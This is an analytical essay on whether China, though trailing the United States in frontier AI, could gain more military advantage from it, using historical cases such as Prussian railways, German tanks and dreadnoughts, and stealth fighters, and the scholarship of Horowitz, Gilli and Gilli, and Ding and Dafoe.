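# China as a fast follower in military AI, compared with earlier exploiters of new military technology

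## Inventors and exploiters of military technology

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the armed forces of both countries want to use it. American laboratories have usually reached each new level of ability first, but China might still gain the greater military advantage from AI. Several states in the last two centuries got more out of a technology in war than its developers did, as Prussia did with the railway and Germany with the tank.

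China's armed forces are called the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes the navy, air force and rocket force as well as the army. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at any given time. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run them.

### Who compares China with earlier followers

Gregory Allen wrote *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, after four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He reported that the Chinese government saw military AI as a chance for "leapfrog development", in which a country that is behind skips a stage. Mobile phones are the usual example, because they spread fastest where few people had landlines. Applied to weapons, the argument is that American strength in stealth aircraft, aircraft carriers and precision munitions becomes a disadvantage,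 because the businesses and politicians with a stake in those programmes will keep them funded. A Chinese think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States would probably spend too much on upgrading mature systems and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete. The Chinese military also has old equipment and vested interests, but Allen thought those interests were weaker, since Chinese military spending had tripled between 2007 and 2017 and few people in China disputed that many existing platforms had to be retired.

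In Axios' *China is playing next-generation leapfrog with the West* (2019), Allen called this "the advantage of being behind". Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, added in the same article that the Defense Department has a powerful "muscle memory" and finds it very hard to leave processes that have worked. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, disagreed about China. He said that it struggled with data quality, manufacturing and cybersecurity, and that the PLA would resist a technology that disturbed its power structures. Zeng Yi, one of the optimists Allen cited, forecast the "leapfrog development" while he was a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company.

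The tank comparison comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper warns that a state can pioneer a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to bring it into operation, and gives the example of Britain's first tanks and Germany's later armoured forces. It covers the example in one sentence, without figures, and does not liken China to Germany. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that the United States risked ending up like the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier but used it mainly to scout for battleships. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) compares Germany's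 naval challenge to Britain before 1914 with China's to the United States, and draws a warning for both sides.

Chinese leaders say they want to lead in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan and stated in its first paragraph the aim to "build China's first-mover advantage". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out the goals of drawing level with the world's advanced countries by 2020, having some world-leading technologies by 2025 and becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Outsiders are the ones who call China a "follower", but Chinese officials concede the facts behind the word. In the plan, the State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In a white paper two years later, the Defence Ministry warned of a "growing technological generation gap",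 a phrase that Kania (2020) connects with fear of falling behind the American military in particular.

### Technology, innovation and advantage

An inventor is the state that first develops or fields a military technology. An exploiter is a state that gains more military advantage from the technology than its inventor does. A fast follower is a state that reaches the leader's technical level soon after the leader does, and it may or may not become an exploiter. For example, if China matched every American AI model within weeks but PLA units never learned to use the Chinese models, China would be a fast follower but not an exploiter.

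A military innovation is a major change in how a force organises and fights, as distinct from the technology it uses. The flat-topped ship was a technology that became part of an innovation when the American and Japanese navies treated it as a moving airfield with its own striking power. In his 2018 article, Horowitz judged that no military use of AI yet amounted to an innovation in this sense, and that AI had not reached even the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War. He made that judgement before the full-scale war in Ukraine, about particular uses he could see at the time. The distinction between technology and innovation still holds, and ranking countries by their best models compares only their technology.

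"More military advantage" is harder to measure because the clearest evidence comes from battle, and the United States and China have not fought a battle using AI. Judging China's prospects therefore requires asking what conditions put earlier followers in a position to overtake, and whether China shares them.

### Adoption capacity theory

In the best-known attempt at a general answer, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that a state needs both the money to buy or build the hardware and an organisation that can bear the changes in recruiting, training and operations. He called this combination adoption capacity. The two requirements vary by innovation, and a state that attempts an innovation succeeds if it can meet both.

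The amount of money a military needs to adopt a technology depends mostly on the price of each unit. It needs less when the technology also has civilian uses, because commercial customers then pay part of the cost. Horowitz gives the example of railways. Merchants wanted to ship goods quickly, so companies built dense networks in many countries, and no army could keep a rail advantage for long.

How much organisational change an innovation demands depends on how far it upsets a force's idea of its purpose, and whose careers it threatens. Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes three signs Horowitz uses to estimate whether a force can cope. The first is how broadly it defines its central task. The United States Marines define theirs broadly and the Army narrowly, which should make the Marines readier to change. The second is the share of its budget spent on experiments.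 The third is its age, counted from the most recent change of regime or defeat in a major war, because he thinks organisations grow rigid as they get older.

Cost affects which states can adopt an innovation at all, and disruption affects how long the first adopter stays ahead. Crossing the two variables gives these expectations:

| Financial cost | Organisational disruption | What should follow | Horowitz's case |
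|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few states adopt, and slowly. The first mover keeps a long lead. | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and pull further ahead of poor ones. The first mover's lead over other rich states is shorter. | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Rich, established forces stumble. Poorer and more flexible rivals can overtake them. | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Many adopt quickly. Nobody leads for long, and rich states lose some of their edge. | None |

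Horowitz coded the battleship as medium on both counts. States that cannot adopt an innovation can look for a counter to it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

China is rich enough that cost matters less for it than for most countries. Training a capable model takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the finished model is software and can spread cheaply. Horowitz thought AI would diffuse fast if military uses stayed close to commercial ones, and slowly if the important uses came out of defence laboratories. The theory doesn't settle how much organisational disruption AI would cause in China's military, and the answer probably varies with the use. Horowitz considered Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to pick out objects in drone video automatically, easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's rank or career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land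 on one by itself, could have disrupted a good deal more, and the American military declined to fund it.

The theory has weak points that bear on China. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies complains that Horowitz never quite defines organisational capacity. Without a clear definition, it is tempting to infer capacity from the result and assume that any force that adopted the innovation must have been flexible enough. Age is a doubtful sign of rigidity, since an old organisation may have survived precisely because it adapts. Counting age literally from a state's founding or last defeat also gives the odd result that the American military might be younger than China's, because the People's Republic dates from 1949 and the United States withdrew in defeat from Afghanistan in 2021. Finally, the theory covers whether a state adopts an innovation, but not how much of it. The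 reviewer points out that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, although their relative power can't be judged from that.

Gilli and Gilli raised a more damaging objection, about the evidence, in *The spread of military innovations*. They re-examined the case of suicide terrorism, addressed what they saw as problems in Horowitz's research design, and found that the case no longer supported the theory. They thought the explanation had to include the attackers' need for a tactic against technologically superior enemies. Suicide terrorism filled the low-cost, high-disruption row of the table, where a challenger overtakes a rich and established power. With that row in doubt, the claim that being behind can help has to rest on the history of particular states and weapons.

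### Prussia: railways, rifles and the telegraph

Horowitz notes that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, and that the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. Britain had opened the first public steam railway in 1825, and inventors in Britain and the United States had produced working telegraphs by the 1840s. Prussia followed other countries in both technologies but developed its own rifle, the needle gun, which its army adopted in 1841. The needle gun loaded from the breech, so a soldier could reload lying down and fire several times while an opponent with a muzzle-loader stood up to load one shot.

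Prussia changed how wars were planned. Helmuth von Moltke, who took over the General Staff in 1857, had his officers plan mobilisation as a railway timetable, with units, trains and unloading points worked out in peacetime. In 1866, against Austria, Prussia could send troops towards the frontier on five railway lines, while Austria had one. Prussia began mobilising later than Austria but was ready sooner. Moltke sent separate armies into Bohemia by different routes and directed them by telegraph, staying in Berlin until a few days before the decisive battle. The armies converged on the Austrians at Königgrätz on 3 July. Prussia lost about 9,000 men there, while the Austrians and their Saxon allies lost more than 40,000, around half of them as prisoners.

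Prussia's victory over France in the war of 1870 shows that organisation mattered independently of the weapon, because by then the French infantry had the better rifle. The French Chassepot had about twice the range of the Prussian needle gun. France also had good railways, but its reservists criss-crossed the country to reach depots far from their regiments, while Prussia and its German allies moved more than 400,000 men to the frontier in under three weeks. Prussia's steel artillery also made up for some of its infantry's disadvantage.

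Prussia's use of the railway has more in common with AI than the other cases here. Horowitz argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any weapon. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that they keep improving, spread to many uses and need other changes around them before they bring much benefit. The railway was also one, and was largely civilian. The parallel is incomplete, however, because Prussia never fought Britain, which invented the railway. It beat Austria and France, which had also imported the technology but organised it less well. Prussia's victories therefore show that armies with the same equipment can get very different results from it, but not that a follower can beat the leading state. Prussia's lead was also temporary. Other powers copied its staff system and timetables, and by 1914 every large army on the continent went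 to war by rail.

### Germany and the tank

Britain sent the first tanks into battle on the Somme on 15 September 1916, and France followed within months with its own designs. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having tanks, but German officers studied them anyway. They read British theorists, exercised with dummy tanks mounted on cars, and trained on real ones between 1929 and 1933 at a secret school near Kazan in the Soviet Union. In 1927 Britain assembled an experimental mechanised force, the most advanced of its day, but broke it up within two years.

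In October 1935 Germany formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions. Each put tanks under one commander with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them, and they coordinated by radio. This organisation was the military innovation, as the tanks themselves were unremarkable. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,400 tanks, while France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had roughly 4,000, more than 3,000 of them French. About 1,500 of the German tanks were the light Panzer I and II, whose heaviest gun was a 20-millimetre cannon. The best French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns than almost any German tank.

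Germany put its tanks into ten panzer divisions and sent seven through the Ardennes towards a short stretch of the river Meuse. France also had armoured divisions, some only months old, but it had spread a large share of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. Many French tanks had no radio, and in many the commander also had to load and fire the gun. German troops crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

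Historians disagree over how much the panzer divisions explain Germany's victory over France in 1940. The French command had rushed its strongest mobile forces into Belgium and left weaker divisions to hold the Meuse at Sedan, where the Germans attacked. If the French had deployed differently, the war might have been slower and German armour might have earned a different reputation. Still, the Allies had more tanks and much of the better equipment, so neither the number nor the quality of Germany's tanks can account for the result. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have good reason to credit Germany's systematic adoption of tanks.

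How quickly a state can produce a new military technology may depend on the industry it already has. The fall of France does not show this, because the 1940 campaign ended before production mattered. In 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States each built several times as many tanks as Germany, while their armies learned to use them as Germany did. Germany's lead in method lasted perhaps three years against opponents who could both copy it and outproduce it.

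### Germany and the dreadnought

Germany also followed Britain in the naval race before 1914, and lost. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain treat Germany as a world power. His first navy law, in 1898, provided for nineteen new battleships, and his second, in 1900, doubled that to thirty-eight. Like many naval planners of his day, he thought Germany could fight on even terms once it had two battleships for every three British ones. Britain had so many more ships that Germany seemed unlikely to reach that ratio soon.

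Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, explains that the ship made every earlier design obsolete, including Britain's own, and so erased the advantage Britain had built up over decades. Britain and Germany both had to start again, with Britain only about a year ahead. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* similarly argues that a new naval power such as Germany could gain on Britain, after an initial period of inferiority, because it had no large old fleet to convert or abandon. Allen makes a similar argument about American carriers and stealth aircraft.

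The ship counts show the opening and how it closed. The 1907 and 1908 figures are from Sondhaus and include ships under construction. The 1914 figures are common estimates of ships in service.

| | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older battleships, 1914 | about 40 | about 22 | 1.8 |
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, December 1907 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, end of 1908 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
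| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |

Britain kept its lead of nearly two to one in older battleships, but within three years of *Dreadnought*'s launch Germany had almost drawn level in dreadnoughts, the type that mattered. Tirpitz's law of 1908 helped Germany catch up by fixing a rate of four large ships a year for four years and guaranteeing the money. British politics also helped. The Liberal government, elected on a promise to spend less on arms and more on social programmes, had cut its own rate from four ships a year to three and then, for 1908–09, to two.

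A naval scare followed in 1909. British ministers had intelligence reports of German yards laying down ships ahead of schedule, and calculated that Germany might have seventeen or even twenty-one modern capital ships by 1912. Sondhaus considers those figures greatly exaggerated; German yards had collected materials early for two ships and begun one of them a month ahead of time. The alarm still led Britain to order eight large ships in the 1909–10 programme, and it went on building fast. Britain could afford this, as its naval budget in 1908–09 was £35.2 million even with the Liberals economising, while Germany's was £17 million. By August 1914 Germany had about 59 per cent of Britain's strength in modern capital ships, short of Tirpitz's two-thirds target.

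Bellin points out that the German naval programme harmed Germany in ways that ship counts don't show. It drove Britain to settle its quarrels with France and Russia, and from 1912 the British and French navies coordinated their fleets. It also led Germany to neglect submarines, which did more in the war than its battleships. The British and German battle fleets met in strength only once, at Jutland in 1916. Germany sank more ships there but remained under blockade.

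By the definitions above, Germany was a fast follower in the dreadnought but never an exploiter of it. Its chances looked good on paper at the end of 1908, since the technology was disruptive, the lag was short, German steel and armaments firms were strong, and its rival had a great deal of old equipment. The difference from 1940, when Germany exploited the tank, lay mostly in Britain. The Royal Navy could use dreadnoughts to do what it already did, and it adopted them very quickly once it was frightened, whereas the British and French armies had to fundamentally change how they fought to get much value from tanks.

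### Carriers and stealth aircraft

Followers have also failed outright. The Soviet Union had the money, the shipyards and a strong motive to match American aircraft carriers, and it tried for decades. Its *Kiev* class, from 1975, carried helicopters and short-range jump jets. Its first ship able to operate conventional fighters was only entering service as the country collapsed. Horowitz attributes the failure to the difficulty of running the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinating both with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet navy put much of its effort instead into submarines and anti-ship missiles that could sink carriers. Most of the world has made the same choice, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, so a country that fails to copy a technology can still compete with those that have it.

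Stealth aircraft show how long an inventor can stay ahead. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published some of the essential theory in 1962, but American engineers turned it into an aircraft. Stealth aircraft are expensive, very complex and have no civilian market, three features that Horowitz associates with slow diffusion. Modern weapons in general are also much harder to copy than battleships were. Famous cases over-represent successful followers, because few people remember an army or navy that copied a rival's weapon and stayed behind.

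### Six conditions for a successful exploiter

The successes and failures, combined with Horowitz's theory, suggest six conditions that favour a follower. No author cited here proposes them as a set, and a handful of cases cannot prove them.

1. The follower lags only briefly. Prussia had railways and telegraphs about when its neighbours did, and Germany was around a year behind Britain in the dreadnought. With stealth, the United States had more than thirty years in which to train, correct mistakes and build a second generation.

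2. It can get the inputs. A battleship needed armour plate, heavy guns and nickel, and German firms could make or buy all of them. For AI the scarcest input is compute, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips is in the hands of the United States and its partners.

3. Technology has a route from civilian firms to the armed forces. Moltke's timetables would have been useless without lines that railway companies had laid for trade. The route matters more for AI than it did for the tank, since private companies build the leading models. CNAS (2017) saw China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into military development, as a way for the PLA to take full advantage of private-sector progress, even while China lagged in cutting-edge research.

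4. Industry can produce the equipment in quantity. Horowitz's theory leaves quantity out. Germany's experience puts it back: Britain outbuilt it at sea before 1914, and the Soviet Union and the United States outbuilt it in tanks after 1941. If AI's main military effect comes through large numbers of cheap drones, this condition will weigh heavily. If it comes through software for planning and intelligence, factories will matter less.

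5. The military will reorganise around the technology. Prussia had its General Staff and Germany its panzer divisions. The Soviet navy had carriers of a kind and never mastered carrier warfare.

6. The inventor is slow to adopt. Britain between the wars let its lead in armoured warfare lapse. Britain after 1909 did not let its lead at sea lapse, and that was enough to defeat a well-financed challenger with a plan fixed in law.

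Of these conditions, a short lag, inputs, a civilian route and factories allow a follower to compete, but they are not enough to win. France in 1940 had the tanks and the industry to make them, and still lost. Prussia reorganised before its victories in 1866 and 1870, as Germany did before 1940, and no follower in these cases won without doing so. The inventor's slowness is the one condition the follower has little control over, and a follower that looks too threatening may even prompt the inventor to move faster. Tirpitz saw this danger and asked for his fleet in stages to avoid alarming the British, which worked for about ten years.

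## How hard military AI is to copy

A follower can catch up quickly only if it can copy what the leader has. Political scientists disagree about how easily armed forces can copy each other's AI, partly because some mean the AI model and others mean the weapon that uses it. A trained model is a file that anyone with suitable computers can run once they have it. A weapon that uses the model also needs sensors, secure communications, testing and people who know how to operate it.

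### Horowitz's fast and slow scenarios

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz described two ways AI might spread between armed forces. In the fast one, companies develop most of the technology. They can profit from AI without military customers, and some military tasks are close to civilian ones. Labelling vehicles in drone video, for example, is much like labelling holiday photographs. Commercial technology also tends to spread faster than military technology, because companies sell it abroad and competitors copy whatever makes money. Many AI researchers publish their methods, and in 2015 Google released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, to the public. If all this holds, no country keeps a lead in military AI for long, and the gap between the American and Chinese armed forces narrows. They would then compete in other ways, such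 as buying more drones or training and planning better.

Military AI could spread slowly for either of two reasons. Training might stay so expensive that companies in most countries can't afford it, in which case AI would spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments, and espionage. Or the most important military uses might have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is battle management, software that coordinates a whole operation faster than human staff could. Companies have little use for such software, so a rival could not simply adapt a commercial product. Even image recognition needs extra work before an army can rely on it, because an enemy will try to hack or fool it. If AI spreads slowly, whoever masters these systems first could stay ahead for a long time.

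Slow diffusion would not necessarily hurt China. Horowitz expected it to concentrate the competition among the United States, China and Russia, and he thought China might move first. If the PLA developed battle-management software sooner, or were more willing to use it, power in the Asia-Pacific could shift in China's favour.

The models themselves now fit the fast scenario well, so fast diffusion looks more likely in 2026 than it did in 2018. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, and several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Models have also become more general. Horowitz analysed only narrow systems, each built for one task, but a frontier model can now read a map, summarise intercepted messages and write software, so an army that obtains one gets many uses at once.

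The hardware and the military software fit the slow scenario better. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, and the leading American developers do not release the parameters of their best models. Both countries also keep secret much of the software that connects AI to missiles, radars and command posts. Both scenarios can come true if models spread quickly and the systems around them spread slowly, although Horowitz presented the scenarios as alternatives.

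### Gilli and Gilli on complexity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that starting late is no longer an advantage in developing advanced weapons. They accept that around 1900 a late starter could avoid the leader's research costs and mistakes, and spend the savings on improvements.

The Gillis argue that imitation is cheaper and faster than invention only under two conditions. First, the follower must be able to fairly easily acquire the resources it needs to use foreign knowledge, such as laboratories, machine tools, test ranges and skilled workers. They call these resources absorptive capacity. Second, the leader's know-how must spread to other countries before the weapon is obsolete.

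The growing complexity of weapons makes the first condition harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Components can interfere with one another, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. Tolerances are also tiny. Three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Civilian factories rarely have the equipment for such work. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

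Complexity affects the second condition because much of the knowledge becomes tacit, meaning people have it from experience and can't fully write it down. The knowledge is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a small part of what they collectively knew. Even the country that developed a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to produce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left.

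### Germany's dreadnoughts and China's J-20

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on two followers, one of which was Germany. When HMS *Dreadnought* appeared, Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships, and Tirpitz had held back research on turbines and long-range guns. They found that Germany still matched the British design within three to five years. By 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and Krupp's six-inch armour gave about as much protection as eight-inch British plate. Germany could catch up because its steel and chemical industries already had most of the skills needed to build a dreadnought.

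China had far more foreign help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts had taught Chinese workers to assemble an earlier fighter. The J-20 programme began in the late 1990s and put the aircraft into service in 2017, but Andrea and Mauro Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22. Parts of its airframe were too visible to radar, its engines were weak, and its flight-control software had faults. China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and the advanced engine meant for the J-20 had exploded in a ground test.

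Copying didn't save much money either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but it works out to 16 to 30 per cent on those estimates.

The contrast between Germany's three to five years and China's twenty is less stark than it seems. The F-22 also took about twenty years from project start to entering service in 2005, so China developed its stealth fighter about as quickly as the United States had, although it had previously built only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China's fighter entered service twelve years after the F-22. That delay is shorter than twenty years, but still several times Germany's with the dreadnought.

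### The replies

Robert Farley, a political scientist, took seriously the argument that military technology is hard to copy in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019). Many scholars of international relations assume that great powers acquire each other's weapons fairly smoothly, and he thought they might have to rethink how rising states overtake established ones. He also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country.

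The Gillis argued in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that having the second-best military technology might be worth little. Radars keep improving, so small flaws in a stealth aircraft let an enemy detect it from further away. This is a good argument about whether a J-20 can beat an F-22. It is weaker for a war over Taiwan, where J-20s could also attack non-stealthy older fighters, tankers and radar aircraft.

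Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the dispute in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters in the journal that had published the original article. In his 2018 article, Horowitz had already called stealth an outlier that had proved harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. If he is right, the J-20 is a poor guide to AI. The Gillis had picked it as a case where copying should have been easy because China had unusually good help. But the technology was also unusually hard to copy, and comparing one type of ship with one type of aircraft can't show how much each factor mattered.

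Another objection is that a follower may not need the complex weapon. Mauro Gilli accepted part of this in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*. Gady pointed out that an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars or less and an American carrier over $13 billion. Gilli replied that the United States could impose costs in the same way, as it had when its B-1 bomber pushed the Soviet Union into buying expensive air defences. He also said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because the drones of the time were vulnerable to basic countermeasures. That judgement now looks wrong. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have both used cheap drones in enormous numbers, and the drones have caused a large share of the casualties, which makes a lead in complex weapons less valuable.

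### The J-20 since 2019

China has since built the J-20 in quantity. Firstpost's *More 5th-generation fighter jets with China, more combat-hardened pilots in Russia* cites Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who estimated the fleet at about 50 in 2020 and at least 320 by late 2025. He estimated that annual production rose from around 20 aircraft to 120 over the same period. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production in 2011, although it also has several hundred F-35s. Bronk's report projects around 1,000 J-20s by 2030. Five more years at 120 a year would bring the fleet to about 920, so the projection assumes output will keep rising.

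The quality of the aircraft is harder to judge. According to The Aviationist (2025), China's new WS-15 engine might not match the best Western engines in performance or turbine blade materials, but it meets the Chinese air force's needs. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) covered an analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe, a fellow at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. He wrote that problems with the older WS-10 and AL-31F engines limit how often J-20s can fly. He also thought that China had designed its newer stealth fighter, the J-35, for impressive hardware and had given less attention to tactics and adaptable software.

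The Gillis were therefore right that engines would trouble China for years, and the available evidence still suggests that the J-20 is the inferior aircraft. But their article gave little reason to expect China to be building 120 a year by 2025. Larger numbers can make up for some of the difference in quality, as they did for the Soviet Union in other weapons.

Ecklebe's praise for Chinese air defences challenges the Gillis more directly. He considered them formidable because the PLA had combined data from early-warning radars, passive detectors and satellites in shared command centres. Military AI depends heavily on this skill, systems integration, which the Gillis considered so hard to acquire. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributed most of the PLA's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from elsewhere, while noting that advanced technology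 is difficult to copy.

### Electricity and the submarine

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe followed up the common comparison of AI with electricity by studying how electricity affected armed forces. They expected a general-purpose technology such as electricity to have many small effects throughout a military, and to help indirectly by making factories more productive. They also expected the benefits to arrive late, because people need new skills and organisations have to change.

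Ding and Dafoe mainly argue that a general-purpose technology should favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of its development takes place in the civilian economy. They therefore disagree with Horowitz that commercial technology will tend to narrow military gaps. In their view, buying a single piece of a technology, such as one electric generator, does not amount to adopting it across an army.

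To test this, they compared Britain and Russia in electricity and submarines up to the end of the First World War. The submarine appeared in the same period and also changed warfare, but it had few uses and hardly any civilian market. If Russia had lagged equally in both, the reason might have been general poverty or conservative officers. A lag mainly in electricity would point to Russia's weak electrical industry.

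Ding and Dafoe found that Russia lagged much further behind in electricity, although its military had tried hard to catch up by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising companies. These efforts had some success. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, which it could not replace when the First World War cut off supplies. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans had access to Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. By 1914, half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its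 guns through a central electrical system.

The gap between the two countries was smaller in submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and had launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916–17.

The design is clever, but two countries are not much evidence, and the number of ships a submarine sinks depends on where it patrols and what sails past. The submarine is also an imperfect comparison because industrial weakness held back Russia's submarines too. Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote that Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines.

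The evidence that militaries were slow to adopt electricity is stronger. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. Britain put radio on its warships in 1900, and Russia and Japan used it in their war of 1904–05, but even the Royal Navy had only a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The US Navy took about fifteen years to fully adopt radio, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Germany's air force was not fully equipped with radio until 1938.

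Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s, when researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. If AI takes as long as electricity did, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge some evidence that the delay has been shorter for more recent technologies, and AI has improved very quickly since they wrote. But the use of AI in combat today does not refute their argument, because navies also used radio in war long before they adopted it throughout their fleets.

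### When the follower has a strong civilian industry

China's position is very different from Russia's in 1914. It has the world's second-strongest civilian AI industry, with its own leading companies and many engineers. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the PLA should get much more out of AI than Russia's forces got out of electricity, and more than any other rival of the United States. Their theory gives no reason to expect China to overtake the United States while American industry is stronger and has equally good links to the armed forces, but China would have an opportunity if its own links were better.

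The US Army's early use of electricity shows what links between the military and civilian industry involve. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, but it later switched because of the cost of separate systems. An army that wants to use commercial AI has similar problems with pay and technical standards. Ding and Dafoe cite research by the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung that found weak links between China's military and civilian sectors in information technology, but it predates the current AI industry.

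They also think a wide supply of capable engineers matters more to an army than star researchers or the most advanced models. If so, a few months' lead in frontier models is a poor measure of military advantage, especially when the process takes decades.

Scholars are still debating this argument. Ding applied it to economic competition in a 2024 book, which *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed. Drezner, who had earlier argued that general-purpose technologies do more to even out power between states than prestige projects do, called his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics could matter a great deal to the military version of the theory, because governments strongly influence how companies and armed forces work together.

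Gilli and Gilli would expect China's civilian companies to help less, because they think civilian skills no longer transfer easily to weapons. The disagreement is partly about which military tasks matter. The Gillis studied fighters and submarines, while Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support most. Chinese companies already do similar work for civilian customers, so they should be able to help the PLA with logistics sooner than with a fighter's radar.

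### Copying a target-recognition system

A hypothetical system shows which parts of military AI are easy to copy. Suppose the PLA wants drones that can find American mobile missile launchers on a Pacific island and send their positions to a missile unit.

The image-recognition model is the easy part to copy. Researchers have published the methods, and developers offer open-weight models that a team can download and adapt. A copied file is identical to the original, whereas a copied turbine blade may be slightly worse. Both of the Gillis' conditions hold here, since China has the computers and the engineers, and much of the know-how is public. Within weeks, a good team could build a prototype that works on ordinary photographs.

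The team then needs data to train the model on the actual targets. The model has to recognise a particular launcher from above, at night, through haze and under camouflage netting, perhaps in infrared or radar images. Stealing an American system would not help much, because the United States would have trained it to find Chinese launchers. The PLA would learn more from it about hiding its own launchers. China can collect images of American equipment in peacetime from satellites and patrols, but it has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little footage of enemies who are hiding and shooting back. The United States has years of drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan, but much of it shows insurgents in civilian vehicles, so it has a similar problem with Chinese targets.

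The Gillis' argument applies best to connecting the model to the drone and the missile unit. The model must run on a small computer with limited power, using pictures from a moving camera. Other software has to turn a spot in the picture into coordinates accurate enough for a missile, and the drone has to transmit them while the enemy jams its signals. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli thought AI could only complement the judgement of experienced designers. AI models can now write and test much software by themselves, which should make this stage faster for both China and the United States. The PLA would still have to fly the drones to find out what goes wrong.

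Testing takes longer than a prototype's accuracy might suggest. Suppose the island has 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, and the system detects 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of other vehicles for them. It would find 19 launchers but also flag about 100 other vehicles, so five out of six alerts would be wrong. The missile unit would waste most of its missiles and might kill many civilians.

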